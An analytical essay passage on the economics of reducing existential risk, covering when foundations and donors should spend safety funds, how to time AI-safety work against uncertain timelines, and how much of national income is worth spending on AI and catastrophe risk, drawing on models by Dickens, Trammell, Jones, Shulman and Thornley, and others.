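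Waiting may bring no gain. Erasing information moves disorder, or entropy, out of a computer's memory and into something else. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that this does not have to be the background radiation. The present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and heat flowing from a hot one to a cold one can drive an engine that pumps entropy out of the memory and into the cold object until the two temperatures are equal. The number of possible erasures depends on how much more entropy the objects can absorb, so it is the same now as in a trillion years.

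On this account, waiting for the cold begins to pay only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature within it. The only remaining difference is then between the matter and the background. If the matter has a temperature *T*₁ and the background a temperature *T*₂, the number of erasures available is proportional to

*T*₁/*T*₂ − 1 − ln(*T*₁/*T*₂).

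For matter at 30 degrees above absolute zero, this gives 6.7 when the background is at 3 degrees and nearly 10,000 when it is at 0.003 degrees, about 1,500 times as much. An impatient civilisation would lose almost all of this gain. Once it had cooled its matter to the background temperature, each later fall in the background temperature would create only a tiny temperature difference, and the number of erasures available is proportional to the square of that difference. Using these differences as they appeared would yield practically nothing, even over a very long time.

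Bennett and colleagues also note that computing involves a loss similar to friction, which falls as each operation takes longer. But errors build up with time, so there is a best speed at which to compute. This may be a reason to use a stock of resources slowly, but it doesn't justify leaving the stock unused.

Their reply seems convincing for the present universe, though they concede that their simple model leaves out several features of an expanding one. Physicists are still working on how Landauer's principle applies in an expanding universe. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) considers whether the relevant temperature comes from a cosmic horizon. If Bennett and colleagues are right, a civilisation should still gather matter before stars waste its energy or it recedes out of reach. Once the matter is securely stored, leaving it unused while the universe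 cools brings no return, so *g* is zero and the *h*/η rule applies again. Any remaining hazard is then a reason to start using the stock, though very slowly if the hazard is very low.

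## When to spend money and work on reducing risk

Spending on safety changes the hazard rate, so the depletion rule in the last section is not enough to decide whether a foundation should spend its safety fund now or invest it for later.

### Now or a century from now

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, describes an earlier model in which a foundation spends its whole fund either now or in a hundred years. The hazard rate stays at *h* until the foundation acts, every reduction is permanent, and each further reduction costs more than the last. If the fund is *x* times the cost of halving the hazard rate, spending it lowers the rate to *h*/(1 + *x*).

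Spending the fund now therefore raises civilisation's expected lifetime from 1/*h* years to (1 + *x*)/*h*. Let *G* be the factor by which the fund would grow over a century, and *S* the chance that civilisation survives that century without help. Waiting then gives an expected lifetime of

(1 + *xGS*)/*h*.

Waiting is better if *GS* is greater than 1, which is very nearly the same as the fund's yearly return exceeding the yearly hazard. Dickens averaged a collection of published estimates of existential risk and got 0.23% a year; the highest was 0.71%. Ordinary investments usually earn a few per cent a year after inflation, so in the model waiting is better under any of these estimates. At a return of 2% and a hazard of 0.23%, waiting a century makes the gain nearly six times as large.

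The model strongly favours waiting because the foundation can lower the risk for ever whether it acts now or in a century, and a century is a small part of that time. The model also gives no date to stop waiting. After a hundred years, the same comparison favours waiting another hundred, and this continues until the fund owns so much of the world's wealth that it can no longer earn the usual return. The assumed return may also be too high. Safety work is mostly people's time, so if wages rise by 1.5% a year, a fund that earns 2% can buy only about 0.5% more work each year. That is still above Dickens's average estimate of the hazard, but below the highest estimate.

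### Temporary reductions and other people's money

Many safety measures need continued funding, because inspectors must be paid every year and stockpiled vaccines expire. If spending lowers risk only in the century when the money is spent, a later gift can remove at most one century's risk, however much the money has grown. In Dickens's calculation, a foundation with more than 2.7 times the halving cost should then spend now, regardless of the return it could earn by waiting. A much smaller fund may still do better by waiting, because it can grow a lot before it reaches that limit.

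Later spending by other people also favours spending now. Suppose that in a century they will spend *Y* times the halving cost and lower the hazard rate permanently to *h*/(1 + *Y*). A small fund should then wait only if *G*, its growth over the century, exceeds about

1 + 100*h*(1 + *Y*).

The second term is the value of getting through this century. Money that could halve the risk later could be spent on reducing it now instead. Those who survive as a result can expect a future 1 + *Y* times as long as they could without the other people's help. The table gives the break-even return at a hazard of 0.2% a year.

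| Others' later spending, as a multiple of the halving cost | Yearly return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% |

If other people's efforts will reduce existential risk from one in six this century to one in a million in each later century, a small fund has to earn about 11% a year for a hundred years to justify waiting, and hardly any investment does that. A belief in a short time of perils can therefore reverse the two-date model's conclusion, provided that money spent today can affect this century's risk.

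A gift may also attract new donors and researchers, which would make spending a kind of investment. This is a weaker reason to give now than it seems, because if each gift leads other people to give more over the following hundred years, a gift made a century later would start the same process with more money. The case for giving now is much stronger if the field can keep growing faster than the fund. In Dickens's numerical search, growth of more than 1% a year was usually enough to favour giving now, but Dickens did not entirely trust the program to find the best plan.

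### Dividing a fund over many periods

When reductions are temporary, the best plan usually spreads spending over time. Suppose that period *i* has a baseline risk *a*, and that spending *x* in that period leaves a risk of

*a* × *x*^(−*e*).

Here *e* measures how effectively spending reduces risk. If *e* = 1, doubling the spending halves the remaining risk. Civilisation has to survive every period to reach the distant future, so the foundation should minimise the sum of the remaining risks.

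Under the best division, moving a dollar from one period to another brings no gain. The last dollar spent in a period reduces risk by *e* × *a* × *x*^(−*e* − 1), and this has to be the same in all of them. Solving for *x* gives

*x* proportional to *a*^(1/(1 + *e*)).

With *e* = 1, ideal spending is proportional to the square root of the baseline risk. If the baseline falls a millionfold after this century, ideal spending per century falls only a thousandfold. It falls ten-thousandfold if spending is less effective (*e* = 0.5) and a hundredfold if spending is more effective (*e* = 2). Spending falls more slowly than the risk because the first few dollars in a safe century still buy a large proportional cut in a small risk.

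Spending a thousandth as much in each safe century as in the present one can add up over a long future. If ten thousand safe centuries follow the dangerous one, they should together receive ten times as much as the present century, so the foundation should save 91% of its fund. If only a hundred follow, it should save 9%.

Investment returns change this a good deal. If money earns *g* a year, a dollar needed in year *t* costs only (1 + *g*)^(−*t*) dollars today, and the rule becomes

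*x* proportional to [*a*(1 + *g*)^*t*]^(1/(1 + *e*)).

Later spending is larger than before, since money saved for later buys more. With *e* = 1 and a 2% return, spending would get back to its present level about 700 years after the thousandfold drop. But the amount to set aside today is smaller, because it grows faster than the spending it has to pay for. At 2%, the ten thousand safe centuries together need only about 0.06% of the fund, instead of 91%, so nearly all of it can go towards getting through the dangerous century.

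The same rule shows how quickly to spend within that century. The table assumes a return of 5%, *e* = 1, and a baseline risk that is constant during the years of danger and zero afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Share of the fund to spend in the first year |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 2.6% |
| 50 years | 3.4% |
| 20 years | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 11% |
| 5 years | 21% |

The power law exaggerates the value of very small sums because it makes risk infinite when spending is zero, whereas in the two-date model zero spending leaves the baseline risk unchanged. If the remaining risk is instead *a*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is spending as a multiple of the halving cost, a safe century with a millionth of the present danger should get nothing until the foundation has spent 999 times the halving cost on the present century. No existing fund is likely to be that large, so under this formula the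 foundation should save nothing for the safe centuries, even without investment returns.

Both versions assume that safety spending reduces risk only in the year it is spent, like paying guards. But a research discovery made this year can reduce the risk in every later year. That favours earlier spending, unless researchers cannot yet tell which discoveries they will need.

### The timing of work

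A donor can save money for twenty years, but researchers can't save their time and can only choose how to use it. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of labour, Ord examined this choice and described five effects.

The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. This nearsightedness favours later work. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the main danger came from something else, or that industry would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific danger would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

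The other four effects favour earlier work. Course setting means finding and correcting a mistaken direction, which does more good the sooner it happens. Self-improvement includes training people and making organisations more efficient, and the benefits last for years. Growth covers raising money and recruiting people. Ord suggested that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Serial depth means that some research has to proceed in a fixed order, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost time. Ord was least sure of this effect, since examples from business suggest a delay of a couple of years at most.

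Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and moving towards direct research in the decades after that. He relied partly on a survey in which AI experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. He also relied on the view that the 22nd century might well hold more existential risk than the 21st, which someone who believes in a short time of perils would reject. That decade ended in 2024, so even on this schedule, direct research should now be taking a larger share of effort. One reader argued in a comment that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because doing interesting research is also a way to attract people who want to do research, and a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk.

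Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a further reason to work early. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it, probably in a richer world that takes it more seriously, but if it arrives early, only people working now can help. Because extra work has diminishing returns, an hour of work is worth most if the danger arrives early, when few other people will have contributed.

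The argument can be put in numbers. When the difficulty of a problem is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth an amount proportional to 1/*R*, where *R* is all the work that people will do before the deadline. The value of working on a particular case is therefore proportional to

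*P* × *n*/*R*,

where *P* is the probability that the case arises and *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to human-level AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") or in the fifty years after that ("later"), and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable. In a second model, work done today is assumed to attract more work in proportion, so the field keeps growing until human-level AI arrives. The later case has more time to benefit from this growth, so extra work on the early case was only about 0.66 times as valuable.

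These numbers are very uncertain. Taking the lowest estimate of every factor in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and taking the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case was several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that researchers were perhaps neglecting the early one. If so, one reason may be that people would be embarrassed to spend twenty years preparing for something that probably won't happen in that time and will then seem to have been impossible all along.

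The probabilities have changed since 2015. By October 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. On those forecasts, AGI was about equally likely to arrive in each of Cotton-Barratt's two periods. If the other medians still held, work on the early case would be about fifteen times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second.

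Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon, while building a strong AI safety field in China is more valuable if it comes later. Some work for the later case also has to begin now because it takes so long. Forethought acknowledges that direct work aimed at an early date also trains researchers, who can turn to other problems if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

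### When the deadline is unknown

Dickens's 2021 model applies the same uncertainty to a fund. In the model, AGI arrives at an unknown date and kills everyone unless researchers have already done enough safety work, but nobody knows how much is enough. A single funder controls all the money for this work and decides once a decade how much to spend, while the rest earns a return. If AGI turns out to be safe, the funder gets value equal to the logarithm of the remaining money.

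If the median date for AGI's arrival is about 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, increase spending to about 3% of the fund a year within a few decades of the median date, and then reduce it if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median date is a hundred years away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year afterwards. If it is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived.

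The figures are low partly because leftover money is counted as valuable. William Kiely objected in the comments that if safe AGI could protect humanity from later risks, the survivors would have the whole long-run stock of resources, and money left in a charitable fund would hardly matter. He concluded that the funder should then only maximise the chance of a safe outcome. The objection seems right if one accepts the last section's comparison of present wealth with the long-run stock. Dickens replied that an earlier version did maximise that chance, and that it too gave faster spending when AGI was closer. The best spending rate in that version was a much larger share of the fund each decade, and in some cases the whole fund at once.

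Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, do maximise the chance of success, in a more detailed model. Their funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Let *M* be the fund, *g* its rate of return, and *x* and *y* the yearly spending on research and influence. The fund changes each year by

*gM* − *x* − *y*.

The stock of research grows in proportion to research spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending makes it grow only 1.23 times as fast. The stock also loses about 3% of its value each year as methods go out of date. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns, and competition makes it more expensive over time. It halves in less than three years unless the funder keeps paying for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases,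 the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work useless.

Under the resulting schedules, the funder spends between 5% and 35% of its fund a year over the first decade, compared with about 3% at most by actual funders of AI safety at the time. The rate is highest when the median date for AGI is 2030 and safety is hard. If safety is hard but the median date is 2050, the rate falls to about 5%, because the funder is on the flat lower part of the curve, where a little more preparation achieves almost nothing. It does better to save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part. With a median date of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate is about 12%.

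Getting the schedule exactly right matters less than these differences suggest. In most cases, the best plan raises the chance of success by only 5–15% (relative) over spending just each year's returns and keeping the fund at a constant size. The gain over spending a steady 4% a year ranges from 1.55%, when safety is hard and AGI comes late, to 39.3%, when safety is of medium difficulty and the median date for AGI is 2030.

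Users can set about forty inputs, and Cook admits sometimes spending only five minutes on an estimate. The most obvious problem is the estimate of available money. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and assumed that $4 billion of it would go to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after they published. By their calculations, halving the starting fund lowers the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%. Cutting the fund to a tenth lowers the chance to 9%, and the funder should then save more and spend a smaller share at first.

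They also consider a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive. If funders could usefully spend 10% of their money in the last six months before AGI, the chance of success would rise by 36% in relative terms. Surprisingly, the possibility of an alarm also raises the best rate of spending before the alarm. But their formula allows different exponents for money spent before and after the alarm. When the exponents differ, the result depends on whether money is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. Their main results exclude this last-minute spending.

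Money saved for a final crisis is worth little if nobody can spend it well in time. MacAskill has argued for saving some money for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself, while still funding good opportunities now, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that donors who suddenly increase their giving tend to give badly. Projects take time to show results, and funders who give more now can learn which ones worked. This argument is persuasive for new organisations and research programmes, but weaker for things a funder could buy quickly in an emergency.

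Being wrong about when AGI will arrive can make a funder's spending much less effective. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates that a funder who is nearly certain of a medium-term date, then learns that AGI is coming soon, does 40% better by changing plan. A funder who makes the opposite discovery gains 20%. If AGI comes late, a funder can still spend the money it saved unnecessarily, but it can't recover the years lost by starting too slowly.

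Dickens (2026) returned to the subject in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, which sets out a plan for a personal charitable fund. The plan assumes that the money will no longer matter once AI has transformed the world, and aims to give the same amount every year until then. This drops the assumption that Kiely criticised. If each year's giving has logarithmic value, the last section's rule for η = 1 applies, and the donor should give the fund divided by the expected number of years left. Someone who expects ten years should give a tenth this year. Someone who thinks five and fifty years are equally likely should plan on the average, 27.5 years, and give only 3.6%, despite a 50% chance that most of the money will never be useful.

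### Patient and impatient funders

Cook and Corlouer assume a single funder, which is an approximation because several donors with different aims usually support the same cause. Each donor then has to consider what the others will do if it waits. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), by the economist Philip Trammell, examines this problem and allows costs, interest rates and discount rates to change over time.

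Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, works through a simpler case in which two donors with fixed budgets fund the same public good, but one has a higher rate of pure time preference. In the simplest equilibrium, this impatient donor does all of the spending up to some date, and the patient donor does all of it afterwards. The patient donor thinks the impatient one is already spending too much in the early years, and so saves everything for later. The impatient donor can take advantage of this by spending even faster, knowing that the patient one will cover the later years.

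A patient donor's wait before spending can be very long. Suppose value is logarithmic, the two donors have equal funds, the impatient one discounts at 2% a year and the patient one at 0.2%, and both commit to their schedules at the start. The patient donor then spends nothing for 120 years. If the patient donor has 1% of the combined money, the wait is about 345 years. In Trammell's model, a law that forced a patient donor with a very small share of the money to spend a minimum fraction of the fund each year would harm that donor nearly as much as confiscating the whole fund.

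The patient donor waits much less time if the period of high risk is brief. Suppose that spending is equally useful in every year of danger and useless once the danger ends, at a date both donors know. With the same equal funds and discount rates, the patient donor waits 39 years if the danger lasts a century, 22 years if it lasts fifty years, and just under ten if it lasts twenty. The patient donor still starts spending after the other donor, but spends everything before the danger ends. If the danger lasted fifty years, a donor who waited 120 years would have a very large fund that could no longer reduce the risk.

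Even these shorter waits make sense only if impatient donors are spending heavily on the same danger. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, reports that it asked Trammell whether COVID-19 was the kind of crisis patient donors should save for, and that he thought it probably wasn't, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors were already willing to pay to prevent it. By contrast, nearly all of the loss from an existential catastrophe would lie in the distant future, even if the catastrophe happened soon, and someone who discounts at 2% a year gives that future almost no weight. Impatient donors may therefore spend far too little on existential safety during the dangerous period, in which case a patient donor has no reason to let them spend first.

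Trammell, who helped to design the Patient Philanthropy Fund, has described a similar exception. Inside Philanthropy (2021) quotes him as expecting the fund to do most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". A time of perils would be such a spike, so a patient fund should spend if its managers recognise one, though they might not do so until much of the danger has passed.

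In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) also argues against waiting to give. If a donor gives $10 billion to the world's poorest people now and they invest it at 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, as much as a foundation could give them then by investing it on their behalf. They should prefer to have the money now because they can also spend some of it sooner if they need to. Bouchard's second argument is that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion could save about 1.8 million lives today. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and even $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.16 million.

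Trammell replied on 29 December that the post did not address his argument, which rests on people valuing their own future, or their descendants' welfare, too little. In his view, a donor who cares equally about everyone should therefore be more patient than the recipients would like. The argument requires only that, until patient donors control a large share of the money for the cause, giving at some later date is probably better than giving now. That date need not be exactly a century away. Two days later, Bouchard said that the post was a quick treatment of whether to practise patient philanthropy at all, and listed practical objections, such as the near certainty that governments would ban foundations that grew too powerful. Trammell answered that such considerations probably did not outweigh the central point, but that "they might." Bouchard then objected to building an argument on numbers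 that nobody can know, and mentioned a forecasting exercise in which a small change of wording changed people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

Neither side's argument applies easily to existential risk. Bouchard's first argument requires recipients who can invest the money themselves, but most people who would benefit from greater safety do not yet exist. The point about cost applies better, because safety work may also become more expensive as wages rise and researchers use up the easiest measures. Trammell's conclusion that some later date is probably better depends on the good still being worth funding then. That may be true of reducing poverty for a very long time, but if a danger will end this century, the money must be spent early enough before then to pay for work that takes years.

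## How much of today's income is worth spending on safety

Unlike a foundation, which already has its fund and only has to choose when to spend it, a society has to raise money for safety by consuming less. How much less it should consume depends on how much risk the money removes, and on whether the value at stake includes the long-run future or only the lives of people now alive.

### The basic condition

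Suppose a society has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. Let δ(*x*) be the risk of a catastrophe soon afterwards, which falls as spending rises, and let *V* be the value of everything the survivors would go on to enjoy. The society should choose *x* to make

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))*V*

as large as possible. Another dollar for safety costs *u*′(*c*), the value of the last dollar of consumption, and gains the fall in risk times *V*. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

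*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)*V*.

If even the first dollar spent on safety does less good than consuming it would, the society should spend nothing on safety. Otherwise it should keep spending until another dollar would remove too little risk to justify the lost consumption. As spending rises, each further dollar may remove less risk, and each dollar of lost consumption matters more. With η = 2, for example, halving consumption makes the last dollar consumed four times as valuable.

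Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the condition in terms that economists can estimate. Let *s* be the share of income that goes to safety, ε the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *L* the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = ε × δ × *L*.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, an estimate based largely on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Dividing this by average consumption of about $56,000 a year gives an *L* of about 180. If the risk is 1% and ε is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the society should spend about that share of a year's income.

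This counts only people alive today. Including future generations adds the value of their lives to *V*, which can raise it by many orders of magnitude.

### Jones's model of AI risk

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount, but many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

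In the full model, AI might kill everyone once, at the end of a ten-year period. The probability is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If the society spends a share *s* of GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10*s*).

Jones sets η at 2, discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best spending falls to 5.9% of GDP a year.

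Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove between 0% and 100%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, and the period between five and twenty years. On average, the best spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best spending is zero at an initial risk of 0.1%.

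These results appear to understate the cost of safety. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a remaining life at about 122 years of consumption after discounting and ten years of ageing, so the reduction is worth 0.41 years. People would pay almost four times what the extra safety is worth to them. The discrepancy seems to arise because the March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts one year of lost consumption instead of ten.

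The table compares the best spending under Jones's formula with the result of counting the cost in all ten years.

| Risk without spending | Whose lives count | Jones's formula (% of GDP a year) | Counting all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Present people | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% | Present people and one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 2% | Present people | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | Present people | 32.6% | 8.3% |
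| 10% | Present people | 39.5% | 15.8% |

At the baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar spent on safety now buys safety worth only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero at that risk. The finding that 1% of GDP is usually worth spending therefore depends on either a higher risk or cheaper ways of reducing it. Some people do believe the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though those answers were not limited to the next ten years.

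### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for cheaper ways of reducing risk. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovered. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply that the risk of such a catastrophe is at least 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

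Shulman and Thornley propose measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would kill each American with a probability of 5/9. A cut of 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
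2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays at once and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions the paper describes as more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

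The weakest step is the estimate of how much the measures would cut risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. On the cautious figures, the measures break even if they cut the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth. That seems plausible for a field on which governments have spent little, though nobody has measured the effect.

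The $400 billion is about 0.14% of American GDP over the decade. In Jones's baseline, the same sum would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. This difference explains most of the disagreement between their result and the corrected version of Jones's. Jones's curve assumes that the first dollars are only slightly more effective than those that follow, but a society that has neglected a danger probably still has some cheap and effective measures available. Protecting people alive today is therefore a fairly good reason to spend tenths of a percent of GDP. Justifying several percent would require a risk well above 1% a decade, or evidence that safety measures remain effective on a much larger scale.

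### The price of removing all of the risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers how much consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. In the paper's scenarios, AI systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task take over the main decisions. If the systems' goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. If the goals are good at first but the systems cannot correct them as circumstances change, everyone dies later. If neither happens, humanity survives with extremely fast economic growth.

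In one scenario, the risk of immediate extinction is 1%, with another 1% risk of extinction after fifty years. In the April 2026 version of the paper, the society would give up between 12% and 98% of its consumption to avoid both risks, depending on the growth rate and the discount rate. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, it would give up 25%.

These figures assume η = 1, which makes the value of consumption logarithmic. For an immediate extinction risk *p*, the acceptable sacrifice is then

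1 − e^(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/ρ)),

where *g* is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and *C* is present consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value. Faster growth or more patience increases the sacrifice because survivors have more to lose. At a 10% risk of immediate extinction, with the same growth and discount rates as before, the society would give up 87.5% of its consumption.

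The results also depend on *C*. The published figures imply that *C* is about 47,000, which is very high for a multiple of subsistence. If *C* were 100, the lowest figure for the two 1% risks would be 6% instead of 12%. The sacrifice is also less painful than it sounds. With consumption growing at 30% a year, giving up 25% of it sets people back only about a year.

Growiec and Prettner describe the two 1% risks as consistent with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low estimate, which they list as below 0.01%. The two risks add up to about 2%, but they apply only after AI has taken over, and in the illustration of LeCun's view the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%. Someone who agreed with LeCun would therefore pay far less for safety today.

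If η is above 1, the society would give up nearly all of its consumption to avoid extinction, because there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve life. For the same reason, it is reluctant to build the technology. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, it would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if η is 1, but only 0.28% if η is 1.5.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society is spending far too little on AI safety. Their calculation only partly supports this, because it estimates the most that would be worth paying for complete safety, but not how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. Someone might pay half their income for a cure that is sure to work but refuse to pay 1% for a treatment that rarely does.

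### Extinction risk as a discount rate

A hazard rate lowers the value of future benefits just as pure time preference does (see the first section). Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that this makes it harder to persuade people to prevent extinction, because people who come to believe extinction is more likely will care less about the future and may be less willing to pay to protect it.

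The paper separates the yearly risk that one person dies, *m*, from the yearly risk that humanity goes extinct, *M*. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), so the two risks have the same effect. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can largely disregard *m*, since children replace the people who die. If the population is constant, they multiply next year's value by 1 − *M* alone. *M* remains however much people care about later generations, because having children doesn't protect against extinction.

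The effect is real, but the model contains no spending on prevention, and adding it changes the conclusion for many measures. Suppose the hazard rate is constant at *h* and some measure cuts this year's hazard by a fraction *f*. The cut is worth

*f* × *h*/(ρ + *h*)

years of life for the whole society. If ρ is zero, the hazard cancels, as it did in Thorstad's model. If ρ is 2% a year, raising *h* from 0.18% to 1.8% increases the value of the cut nearly sixfold.

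The paradox is stronger for slow projects. A measure that takes fifty years to start working is useful only if humanity survives that long, and the chance of survival is 91% at a hazard of 0.18% a year but 41% at 1.8%. The paradox is weaker if the danger will soon pass. A one-in-six risk confined to this century lowers the expected value of everything afterwards by only a sixth. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe a particular measure will succeed, because people can then approve the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Campaigners may therefore do better to describe a danger together with a way to reduce it.

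### When the long-run stock counts

Adding the long-run stock to *V* can justify sacrifices that almost nobody would accept. In Jones's model, with a risk of 1% and the cost counted for all ten years, present lives alone justify no spending. If the value at stake is a hundred times as large, the best level of spending is about 40% of GDP a year. It rises to 61% if the value is a thousand times as large, and to 96% if it is a million times as large.

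Shulman and Thornley accept that a policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations would demand extreme sacrifice. A government might have to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build permanent underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for this. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley recommend that people who care about the distant future ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

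They claim this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones add less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it spreads, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance that it spreads, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance of catastrophe if it does. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only 0.25 more.

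That is still a large reduction when the long-run stock is at stake. Jones's curve also gives less support to "almost as much" than the example does. At an initial risk of 10%, the spending justified by present lives removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves about 1.7 percentage points that further spending could reduce. The political argument is more persuasive, because a policy that voters soon reverse may achieve less than a modest one that lasts.

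Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also gives little support to building refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, because refuges would save hardly any of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding them by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans contributed an average of $5 each, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

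It is also unclear how much of society's resources the long-run argument would justify spending on safety. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two versions of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. The minimal version might redirect less than 2% of world GDP to the risks from new technology. On the expansive version, improving the far future would still be the best use of additional money after more than half of world GDP had gone to it. They point out that the usual argument supports only the minimal version, because it estimates the value of extra safety spending near today's level and not how quickly that value falls as spending grows.

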